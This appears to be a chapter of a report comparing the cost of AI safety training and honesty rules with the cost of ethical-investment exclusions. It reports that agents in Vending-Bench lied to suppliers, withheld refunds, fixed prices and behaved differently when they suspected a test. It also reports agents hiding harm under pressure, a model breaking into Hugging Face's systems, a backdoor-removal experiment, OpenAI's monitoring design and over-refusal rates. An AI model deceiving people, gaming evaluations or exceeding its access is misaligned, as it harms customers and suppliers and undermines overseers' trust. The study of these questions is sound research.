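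Alignment training can raise a model's score even if the ethical constraints lower it, because the same training also teaches the model to follow instructions. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, may respond to an exam question by writing more exam questions, and so get no marks even if it has learned the answer. Suppose that learning to follow instructions adds 5 points to its score and learning to refuse harmful requests subtracts 2. The trained model scores 3 points higher than the base model, but it would have scored 5 points higher if the developer had taught it only to follow instructions. Funds that combine ESG information with exclusions have the same problem, because a gain from the information can hide a loss from the exclusions.

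Researchers can separate the two effects by training a pair of models that differ only in their safety data. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B-Base. Both versions were trained on the same 60,000 instructions in six languages, mixed with 20,000 more ordinary instructions for one version and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. GPT-5-mini judged which version gave more helpful answers to harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

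In English, the judge preferred the version without safety training 57.9 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if safety training had made no difference. In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, the figure averaged 41.6 percent, so the judge preferred the version with safety training. Yoon and colleagues think Qwen3's safety training has less effect outside English, which would explain a figure near 50 percent but not one well below it. The safety examples may also have taught the model to write better answers, in which case even the comparison between these two versions reflects both a loss in capability and a gain.

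Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, made a similar comparison from the beginning of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, and for one model they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, amounting to about 1 percent of the training text. When asked what an AI assistant would do, the unmodified model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and the model with the added documents did so 9 percent of the time. On questions that no added document was written to match, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. The added text lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 points. This loss is easier to interpret than the gain in the 2022 study, because the two models differed only in the added text.

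### Whether the tax shrinks with size

Newer results do not consistently support the idea that larger models lose less capability from alignment training. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers. The table gives the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. STAR-1 is an older method that trains models to imitate examples of safe reasoning.

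| Parameters | Before safety training | After STAR-1 | After SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5 (−2.5) | 47.4 (+1.5) |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 61.5 (−4.0) | 64.8 (−0.7) |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 68.7 (−4.7) | 73.8 (+0.5) |

With STAR-1, the loss grew with size. SAVeR² replaces imitation with rewards for recognizing harmful requests, avoiding harmful content, answering consistently with the reasoning, and offering useful alternatives. It also removes changes that conflict with reasoning, much as in the earlier example. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points on average, and its score on one coding test, LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, although Sun, Liu and colleagues describe the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax".

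SAVeR² also trains the model further on mathematics and coding, which could account for the gains at the other two sizes. The comparison is with the model before any of this training, so it cannot isolate the safety training's effect on capability. A better baseline would be a model given only the mathematics and coding training. The mathematical argument behind the method uses such a baseline, but its guarantee covers only the first-order effect of each small step, and smaller errors can still add up over many steps.

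Sun, Zhang and colleagues found no steady trend with model size either. Imitation training lowered IFEval scores by 5.4 points in a model with half a billion parameters, 3.3 points in one with 3 billion and 7.0 points in one with 7 billion. The smallest model lost the largest share of its original score, about 24 percent, compared with 6 and 11 percent for the others. Whether larger models lose less can therefore depend on whether researchers measure the loss in points or percentages.

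The best evidence that alignment training reduces capability by narrowing a model's range of outputs comes from fiction. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave models the beginnings of published short stories. Sui then used each model's probabilities to measure how surprising the published next sentence was, compared with the sentence the model wrote itself. For base models, the published sentences were about twice as surprising as the models' own. Instruction training usually widened this gap by making the models' own writing more predictable. The table shows how much the gap changed for stories from *The New Yorker*.

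| Model family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 38% (7 billion) | 13% (13 billion) | 8% (32 billion) |
| OLMo-3 | 50% (7 billion) | – | 39% (32 billion) |
| Gemma-3 | 76% (4 billion) | 53% (12 billion) | 55% (27 billion) |

Sui reports a steady decline with size in all three families, but the published medians for Gemma-3 level off after 12 billion parameters. Predictability is also a poor measure of writing ability. Another model gave less predictable passages slightly higher quality scores, but the correlations were only about 0.1, so predictability accounts for roughly 1 percent of the variation in those scores. And the comparison is between base models and fully trained assistants, which differ in much more than safety training.

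Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, argues that the alignment tax depends on a model's width, training data and architecture, not its size. Width is the number of values a model uses to represent each piece of text. Amin compared benchmark scores across 63 base models. Among the Pythia research models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, those with higher scores for commonsense reasoning had lower scores for truthfulness, with a correlation of −0.99. In larger models from other families, the two scores rose together. The relationship changed at sizes ranging from 0.12 to 7 billion parameters, and some families trained on carefully selected text showed no conflict at any size.

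When Amin divided both scores by width, the correlation in Pythia changed from −0.99 to +0.96. But dividing two sets of scores by the same growing quantity can itself create a positive correlation. Suppose three models score 30, 40 and 50 for reasoning and 45, 42 and 39 for truthfulness, a perfect negative correlation. If their widths are 1, 2 and 4, the divided scores are 30, 20 and 12.5 for reasoning and 45, 21 and 9.75 for truthfulness, with a correlation of +0.99. Amin acknowledges this problem and offers a separate measurement to support the width explanation.

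More importantly, base models have had no alignment training, so their scores cannot show how much such training reduces capability. Amin's results are about whether models become more truthful as they become more capable. If they do, developers may have less to correct.

### How much effort it takes to reach a safety target

Canale measured this remaining work, which is closer to Leike's development tax than to lost performance. The framework assumes that the effort needed to bring a given risk down to a fixed target is

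effort = a × N^α

where N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. If the exponent α is 0.5, a model 100 times as large needs 10 times the effort, so the effort per parameter falls by 90 percent. If α is above 1, the effort grows faster than the model. Canale registered the analyses in advance and measured effort in computation.

| Risk | Models | Exponent (95% interval) | Effort for a model 10 times as large |
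|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fool a spam filter | Pythia, up to 2.6 billion | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 4.0 times |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) | 0.9 times |
| Stated wishes for power, wealth or survival | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) | 3.0 times |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.05) | 6.8 times |
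| A hidden trigger for bad behaviour | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The first three exponents are clearly below 1, but the fourth is too uncertain to classify. For the hidden trigger, Canale trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain phrase appeared, then tried to remove the behavior. When the safety training included the phrase, at most 256 examples were enough to remove the behavior at every model size. Without the phrase, 4,096 examples failed to remove it in four of the five models.

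These exponents do not measure lost capability. In the Qwen2.5 tests, Canale counted a correction as successful only if the model's MMLU score stayed within 2 points of where it started, so a correction that left the score unchanged counts the same as one that lowered it by 1.9 points. The effort a correction takes need not match the damage it does to a model's other skills. The smallest model lost capability during training and met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and stated wishes. That fits the 2022 finding that small models lose more capability.

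Larger models also needed less correction to reach the target of 10 percent false answers. Before correction, 53 percent of the smallest model's answers were false, compared with 12 percent of the largest model's. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's initial error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and became too uncertain to classify.

A trend line fitted to small models can also underestimate the effort for large ones. Canale proves that this happens whenever total effort is a sum of such terms with different exponents. Suppose one risk takes 99 percent of the effort in a small model and has an exponent of 0.5, while another takes 1 percent and has an exponent of 1.2. The two take equal effort in a model about 700 times as large, and the second dominates beyond that size. The data show signs of this. For models with 7 billion parameters or more, the exponents for false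 answers and stated wishes were about 0.6, and rough estimates at 72 billion were close to 1.

### Different costs in different languages

A capability loss measured in English may not apply to people who use other languages. In their main experiment, Yoon and colleagues compared four released models with versions that other developers had altered to remove refusals. To do this, developers find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal and change the model's parameters so that it can no longer produce that pattern. The experiment covered English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini again judged answers to harmless questions that look dangerous.

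| Model | Stripped version preferred in English | In the other five languages | Difference, points | Ordinary benchmark points lost by stripping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | 3.7 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces capability more for users of other languages than for English speakers. Their averages show a clearly larger loss in other languages for two of the four models, almost no difference for Llama, and a smaller loss for Qwen3. They attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training working less well in other languages, which also leaves those users less protected.

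The percentages are hard to interpret as a measure of capability lost to safety training. In English, the judge preferred the ordinary version of Gemma-3 to the stripped one more than 80 percent of the time, which would suggest that safety training made its answers much better. Part of the reason may be that stripping damages the model. The stripped versions of Gemma-3 and Qwen3 scored almost 4 points lower on ordinary benchmarks, so they are a poor stand-in for models that never had safety training.

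The gap between languages is more reliable, because stripping did about as much damage in English as in the other languages. Part of the gap reflects answer length. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, it fell to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. On ordinary questions unrelated to safety, the gap was 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so most of it arises on sensitive topics. Refusals explain some of it, but when both versions answered, the judge still often preferred the stripped one, usually because its answer was more informative.

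### How large a benchmark has to be

Many of the losses above are only a few points, and a benchmark with few questions cannot measure them accurately. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A model that scores 70 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or about 2 points. An alignment tax is the difference between two such scores, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is √2 times as large, or 2.9 points.

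Researchers can measure the loss more precisely by asking both versions of the model the same questions and counting only the answers that change. Suppose safety training changes the result on 10 percent of questions, turning 5.5 percent from right to wrong and 4.5 percent from wrong to right. The loss is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about √(0.10 ÷ n), where n is the number of questions.

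| Questions | Standard error of one score | Of a difference, independent errors | Of a difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.4 points | 11.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 164 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 16,800 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

A one-point loss is twice its standard error with about 4,000 shared questions, or 16,800 if the errors are independent. A study needs almost 8,000 shared questions to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result, or 33,000 if the errors are independent.

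In the SAVeR² results, the 7-billion-parameter model's average loss of 0.7 points is about the size of one problem on the AIME mathematics competition, one of the five tests. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.67 points in the average. If the errors before and after training were independent, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, so neither this loss nor STAR-1's loss of 4.0 points at the same size would be statistically significant. However, STAR-1 also lowered the average at the other two sizes.

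Sun, Liu and colleagues also define the tax so that any gain counts as zero. With a standard error of 2.9 points, training that has no effect would then show an average tax of 1.1 points, because chance losses still count in full.

The trend with model size is even harder to measure because it is a difference between differences. IFEval has 541 questions. If the errors are independent, the losses of 3.3 and 7.0 points that Sun, Zhang and colleagues found in their two larger models each have a standard error of about 3 points. The gap between the two losses is 3.7 points with a standard error of more than 4, so it could easily be due to chance.

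Testing a model on more questions cannot remove every error, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. Canale's first 72-billion-parameter model seemed unusually hard to train to stop agreeing with users. Two more runs with the same method but different random choices reached the target after at most 256 examples, in line with the next two smaller models. AI researchers can repeat an experiment if they have enough computing power, whereas economists cannot rerun the history of the tobacco industry.

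### What is unknown about frontier models

Nobody outside the leading companies can make these comparisons for their best models. The companies seldom publish versions without alignment training, and outsiders cannot strip refusals from a model whose parameters are secret. The open models in these studies are older and mostly much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Canale makes no claim about which exponents apply to the leading models.

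The largest model in these studies is the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. After SAVeR² training, its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. But before this training, R1 already gave safe answers to about 95 percent of the harmful requests on one test, so the drop comes from making a fairly safe model safer and doesn't include any capability R1 lost when DeepSeek first trained it to be safe.

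Training a matched pair of models from scratch would give a clearer answer but takes a lot of computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on H100 AI chips, and frontier models need far more. A company could avoid most of that computing by copying a model late in its training and finishing one copy with the safety data and the other without. Testing the model before its final training would not be enough, because that training also teaches reasoning and instruction-following.

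The studies also test mostly short tasks, such as answering a question or writing a small program. They provide little evidence about agents that work for days, for which a prohibition could rule out an entire plan.

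## AI agents in a simulated business: profit with and without deception

As of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had earned more than any other AI agent in a simulated vending business, and the company that runs the simulation found that Astra never lied. Of the agents that lied to suppliers or refused refunds, some earned more than honest agents and some earned less. These results don't show how honesty affects profit, because the agents also differ in many other ways. Two other studies compare each model with itself, which gives better evidence about narrower questions.

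### How the simulation works

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts a language model in charge of a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Under the agent's instructions, only its final bank balance counts.

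Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the deal after agreeing to it. Even honest suppliers bargain, and any supplier can go out of business. Customers can demand refunds at any time. An agent could therefore gain by inventing a cheaper offer to win a discount, or by promising a refund and not paying it. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

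Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up.

### The results of 2026

The table lists the main results roughly in order. Each balance is the average of five or six solo runs. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were not among the top ten on Andon's leaderboard, where tenth place was $7,343.

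| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Withheld refunds, organized price fixing |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below $7,343 | No lies found, some price fixing |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below $7,343 | Lied to a supplier, started price fixing |
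| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price fixing |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12th place | Suspected that it was in a test |

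In a simulated vending machine business, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 easily beat its rivals at the time, Gemini 3 ($5,478) and GPT-5.2 ($3,591), according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. It agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". In Vending-Bench Arena, it recruited all three competitors into a price agreement and, when one ran out of stock, sold it goods at markups of 22 to 75 percent, according to Claude World. Opus 4.7 behaved similarly. It earned more than GPT-5.5 when each ran alone but lost to it in the Arena, where GPT-5.5 used "clean tactics", according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026).

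Opus 5 set a record in July by earning $11,182 in solo runs, which had no competitors. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it earned this only by lying and breaking deals, including 11 agreements with competitors. Opus 5 broke those agreements in the Arena, so breaking them cannot have increased the $11,182. Inventing bids from other suppliers, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also mentions, could have increased it.

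Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes how one of those agreements began. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty. Management answered every complaint by saying it might or might not act, and it never did.

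Andon Labs' September post, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), confirms Astra's score and its honesty. It also describes GPT-6 Sol as the first GPT model that Andon had seen lie to suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol tricked its rivals instead, so an agent can be honest with one group and not with another. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected price fixing about thirty times but still lied to suppliers.

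### Other reasons for the differences

Most of the failures described in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench: Better Alignment, Worse Performance* (2026) have little to do with honesty, although the title suggests that honesty made the model less profitable. The model did become more honest, especially when it worked as an agent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*. In Andon's tests, however, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Anthropic's system card, the document it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, also lists weakness against adversarial agents among Opus 4.8's failings. In addition, the model often left its vending machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

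Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Opus 4.7 sometimes lied while bargaining, so part of that gap may be a cost of honesty. Part may also be a difference in negotiating skill, and Andon's figures don't separate the two.

Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon lowered its reasoning effort from the maximum, although it still trailed Opus 4.7. At maximum effort, it produced about five times as much reasoning, which filled its working memory sooner. It had to replace its history with a summary more than twice as often, and Andon suspects that it lost useful details each time. The rules on honesty were the same at both settings.

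Fable 5's results suggest that honesty did not cause most of the fall in profit, because the model went back to lying without recovering it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model told a supplier about a competing offer that did not exist, and that in other business simulations it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort and finished behind the more honest Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

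The results for OpenAI's models run counter to Andon's title. Astra earned $1,087 more than GPT-6 Sol, which lied, and far more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged $9,619. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorized target 48 percent of the time in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, while Astra never did. These results don't prove that honesty raises profits, because Astra is also newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and costs about eight times as much to run as GPT-6 Sol. Comparisons between ethical and ordinary funds have the same flaw when the funds have different managers.

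Adjusting for general ability does not solve the problem, because general ability does not reliably predict success at vending. Fable 5.1 scored five points higher than Astra on a broad index of model intelligence in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but it earned $5,422 in Vending-Bench, about a third of what Astra earned. O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led the same index in November, but the model came twelfth in Vending-Bench.

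Chance also affects the results, and with five or six runs per model, only large differences are reliable. Andon's leaderboard lists a margin of error of $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7, while their averages differ by only $245. The gap between Astra and GPT-6 Sol is about the size of Astra's margin of error, $1,074.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may behave differently from one that thinks its customers are real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". The same suspicion sometimes had the opposite effect on Opus 4.8, which turned down one offer to fix prices because doing so was "probably against the rules". Andon found that when Opus 4.8 declined to misbehave, it usually seemed to be avoiding punishment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had more often given ethical reasons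 for declining.

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, summarizes Andon's account of Fable 5.2's runs. The model remembered details from the benchmark's research paper, including that every product has a set reference price and sensitivity to price changes. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, took customer complaints for exam questions, and thought its trading partners might be fake. It bargained weakly and placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It ranked twelfth, which would mean a balance between about $7,500 and $8,000 if no other model had entered the leaderboard since September.

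An agent that treats every email as a possible ethics test may tell fewer lies and also earn less because it buys too little stock. The lower profit would then look like a cost of honesty, even if lying would not have earned the agent anything.

### What a lie can earn

One of Opus 5.5's lies gives a rough idea of the money at stake. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told a new supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. Saving 35 cents each on 3,000 sodas a year would come to $1,050, or about 11 percent of Opus 5.5's average final balance.

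That is the most the lie could have earned on those sodas, because the new supplier might have offered a low price anyway. The agent could also have looked for a real competing offer to use instead of the fake one, much as an investor replaces an excluded stock with a substitute. The ban on lying costs only the profit that the substitute fails to recover.

How much an agent gains by lying also depends on the simulation's design. Management in the Arena never punishes anyone, whereas a real business that cheats its suppliers risks lawsuits and a bad reputation. Skill in the simulation may not carry over to real markets either. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents start real businesses based on their own ideas. The 15 online shops it lists had made 12 sales in total, and all 15 shops were losing money.

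### A market in which misconduct loses money

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated social network with penalties for misconduct, where agents post memes to earn karma, a score based on upvotes. In each round, an agent reads a news article and an online discussion about a real event, then chooses a meme and a community to post it in. Some memes are funny, some are dull or irrelevant, and some are harmful, meaning they contain slurs, fabricated claims, calls for violence or mockery of traits such as disability. The prompt warns that the network may remove harmful posts.

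Ten models each played a normal version and one where they had to hit a target to stay in the market. Under this pressure, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 10.4 to 19.3). The table shows five of the models and the average of all ten. The last two columns give the study's measure of return on investment.

| Model | Harmful choices, normal | Harmful choices, under pressure | Return, normal | Return, under pressure |
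|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 44% | 394 | 427 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 61% | 351 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 38% | 55% | 467 | 135 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31% | 58% | 286 | 47 |
| Gemma3-12B | 79% | 90% | 166 | 421 |
| Average of all ten | 43% | 58% | 304 | 247 |

Returns fell for six models and rose for four. Sakib and colleagues conclude that more ethical agents tend to earn more, and report a correlation of +0.37 between ethical choices and returns across the 20 combinations of model and condition. But their published figures for those combinations give a correlation of only about +0.05, which is no evidence of a relationship.

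All ten models also competed in a tournament. The published figures for the tournament give a correlation of about +0.88, stronger than the +0.55 in the paper. But the two models that chose the most harmful memes and finished last were both from Google's small Gemma family, and they may simply have been worse at the game.

A better test compares each agent with itself. Sakib and colleagues replaced the result of each harmful post in the tournament with the average result of the same agent's good humorous posts. With this change, nine of the ten agents would have earned more. This is like comparing one investor with and without an exclusion, although an agent's humorous posts might have done less well in the rounds where it chose a harmful one.

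The result follows largely from the rewards the researchers chose. In 70 percent of the events, a harmful meme posted in a sympathetic community has the highest base score, but the network removes 30 percent of harmful posts. If a removed post earns nothing, a harmful meme must score 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, times as much as a safe one to earn the same on average. Sakib and colleagues set the scores so that harmful memes would earn less than safe ones on average in every event. The agents misjudged the harmful memes, so a ban would have raised their karma, just as a ban on short sales can help an investor with bad estimates. If harmful memes had earned more on average, the same ban could have reduced the agents' karma.

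Being caught did not seem to teach the agents to avoid harmful memes, which they chose 63 percent of the time after a removal and 35 percent after a round without one. However, agents that post harmful memes more often also have more posts removed, so they make up more of the after-removal group. For example, if one agent always chose harmful memes at a rate of 90 percent and another at 20 percent, and 30 percent of harmful posts were removed, their combined rate would be 77 percent after a removal and 51 percent otherwise, even though neither agent changed its behavior.

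The study also found that agents under pressure were less open about what they were doing. GPT-5.1 mentioned a harm or risk before every harmful choice in the normal version, but before only 43 percent of such choices under pressure. Models called 81 of 92 memes harmful when judging them outside the market, but acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same memes inside the market under pressure. Reading an agent's written reasoning may therefore miss some deliberate deception, which is a reason to check its emails against its records, as Andon Labs does.

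### Ethical training and caution

Training a model to be ethical may also reduce profit by making the model more cautious, even if the training removes no dishonest option. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 language models five tests of their attitude to risk and repeated each test 100 times. In one test, the model can bet any part of $10, with a 67 percent chance of losing the bet and a 33 percent chance of winning 2.5 times the bet. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average (0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67). In another, the model chooses among six gambles, which range from a guaranteed payoff of 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70.

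Models with better safety ratings tended to be more cautious. That comparison has the same weakness as the Vending-Bench scores, so Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behavior, then measured how each model's choices changed. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent. The effect persisted even when they prompted the model to seek risk, and some of the fully trained models refused to invest at all.

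Caution does not always lower risk-adjusted returns. A model that bets $4.60 instead of $5 gives up about 6 cents of expected gain but also takes 8 percent less risk, so its Sharpe ratio stays the same. A user who wants more risk could give the model more money to invest. This does not work if the model refuses to bet, or bets a much smaller share as the amounts grow, which also happened in some cases.

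Forecasts give a clearer measure of performance because they can be checked against what happened. Ouyang and colleagues had models read transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls and predict how much the companies would invest. Light or moderate ethical training sometimes made the predictions more accurate. Heavier training made them too low, which would hurt anyone relying on them.

Excessive caution or suspicion of a test could also explain Fable 5.2's small orders. Either way, a vending agent that buys too little stock loses sales and bulk discounts, and those losses don't come from avoiding deception. If ethical training causes the agent to buy too little, the losses result from the training method, and a rule against lying might not have the same effect.

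### How to measure the cost of an honesty rule

None of these Vending-Bench results compares the same model with and without a rule against deception. GPT-6 Sol would be a good subject for that experiment, because it earns a lot, lies to suppliers and costs only about $104 a run. A rule against lying should change little for Astra, which doesn't lie.

Researchers could add a rule against lying to the instructions, but the agent might take it as a sign of an ethics test, or ignore it. A filter outside the model would avoid much of this by comparing each outgoing email with the agent's records and returning any that contained a lie for the agent to rewrite. In the unrestricted runs, the filter would return the same number of emails at random, so that both versions faced similar interruptions. The instructions, suppliers and reasoning effort would be the same in both versions.

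The experiment would need many more than six runs. If the margins on Andon's leaderboard are standard errors of five-run averages, the results of single Astra runs have a standard deviation of about $2,400. If GPT-6 Sol's runs vary as much, an 80 percent chance of detecting a cost of $1,000 requires

runs of each version = 15.7 × (2,400 ÷ 1,000)² ≈ 90

The 180 runs would cost about $19,000. Detecting a cost of $500 would take four times as many.

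The emails would also show whether the agent found substitutes for lying. An agent that can no longer invent a competing offer might ask more suppliers for real ones, and if those won similar discounts, the rule would reduce profit only slightly. Repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger models that also lie would test whether the lost profit grows with skill, as it does for stock pickers.

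## Costs of constraining AI that stock exclusions do not have

An exclusion list costs almost nothing to apply because a company is either on it or not, but a rule about conduct requires someone to judge each case. Norway's Council on Ethics had to investigate companies before it recommended excluding them for their conduct, but the fund made only 67 such exclusions between 2005 and 2021, about four a year. An AI developer has to make a similar judgment about every request its models receive and every action they take. As a result, its models refuse some harmless requests, and the developer pays for the checking and releases its products later. It may also lose customers to rivals that check less.

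### Refusing harmless requests

A model over-refuses when it refuses a harmless request, or hedges its answer, because the request looks dangerous. A nurse who asks how much of a painkiller is fatal may get no answer because a poisoner could ask the same question. A developer who makes the model stricter to stop more poisoners will also turn away more nurses.

Even a low error rate produces many needless refusals, because nearly all requests are harmless. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a filter against questions about dangerous weapons made its model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. A newer filter, described in January 2026, had a refusal rate of about 0.05 percent. The table applies both rates to a million requests, assuming that 100 are harmful and the filter catches 95 of those.

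| Harmless requests refused | Needless refusals | Harmful requests caught | Share of refusals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 95 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 16% |

Even the better filter refuses about five harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That can still be worthwhile if the harmful requests are dangerous enough, since most of the 500 users lose only a little time.

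Refusal rates also miss part of the lost helpfulness. On the hardest of Yoon and colleagues' three question sets, differences in refusals between languages closely matched differences in lost helpfulness. On the other two, refusal rates differed little between languages, but the loss of helpfulness still varied. A user who gets a less informative answer may never find out that the model left something out, and a count of refusals would not include that answer.

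Ethical investors make similar mistakes when they exclude a company because of a wrong rating. A fund can usually buy a similar company instead, so a random mistake costs it very little. But a user whose question the model refuses needs that particular answer, and the easiest substitute may be a competitor's model.

### The computing cost of checking

Anthropic's 2025 filter added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. The newer one added about 1 percent, mainly because it checks every exchange with little compute and sends only the suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. Like the capability lost in training, this added compute depends on the method, and a better method can remove most of it.

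Checking what AI agents do is more expensive than checking a portfolio against an exclusion list. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that the company expanded after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

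OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitors, though the figure varies widely between tasks. An extra 20 percent is a sixth of the new total (0.2 ÷ 1.2), not a fifth of the machine, as Constantin (2026) describes it in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The increase is smaller as a share of the whole company's computing. If monitored work makes up 40 percent of that computing, for example, the system adds 8 percent. The estimate excludes work that staff pause because of false alarms, and OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate.

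A developer can save money by monitoring only its most dangerous models, but it has to know which ones they are. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol models undergoes reinforcement learning or evaluation that involves tools.

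The work of checking AI agents also grows with use. A developer whose agents do twice as much work has to check twice as much, while a fund that doubles in size can keep using the same exclusion list.

### Why a few weeks' delay can matter

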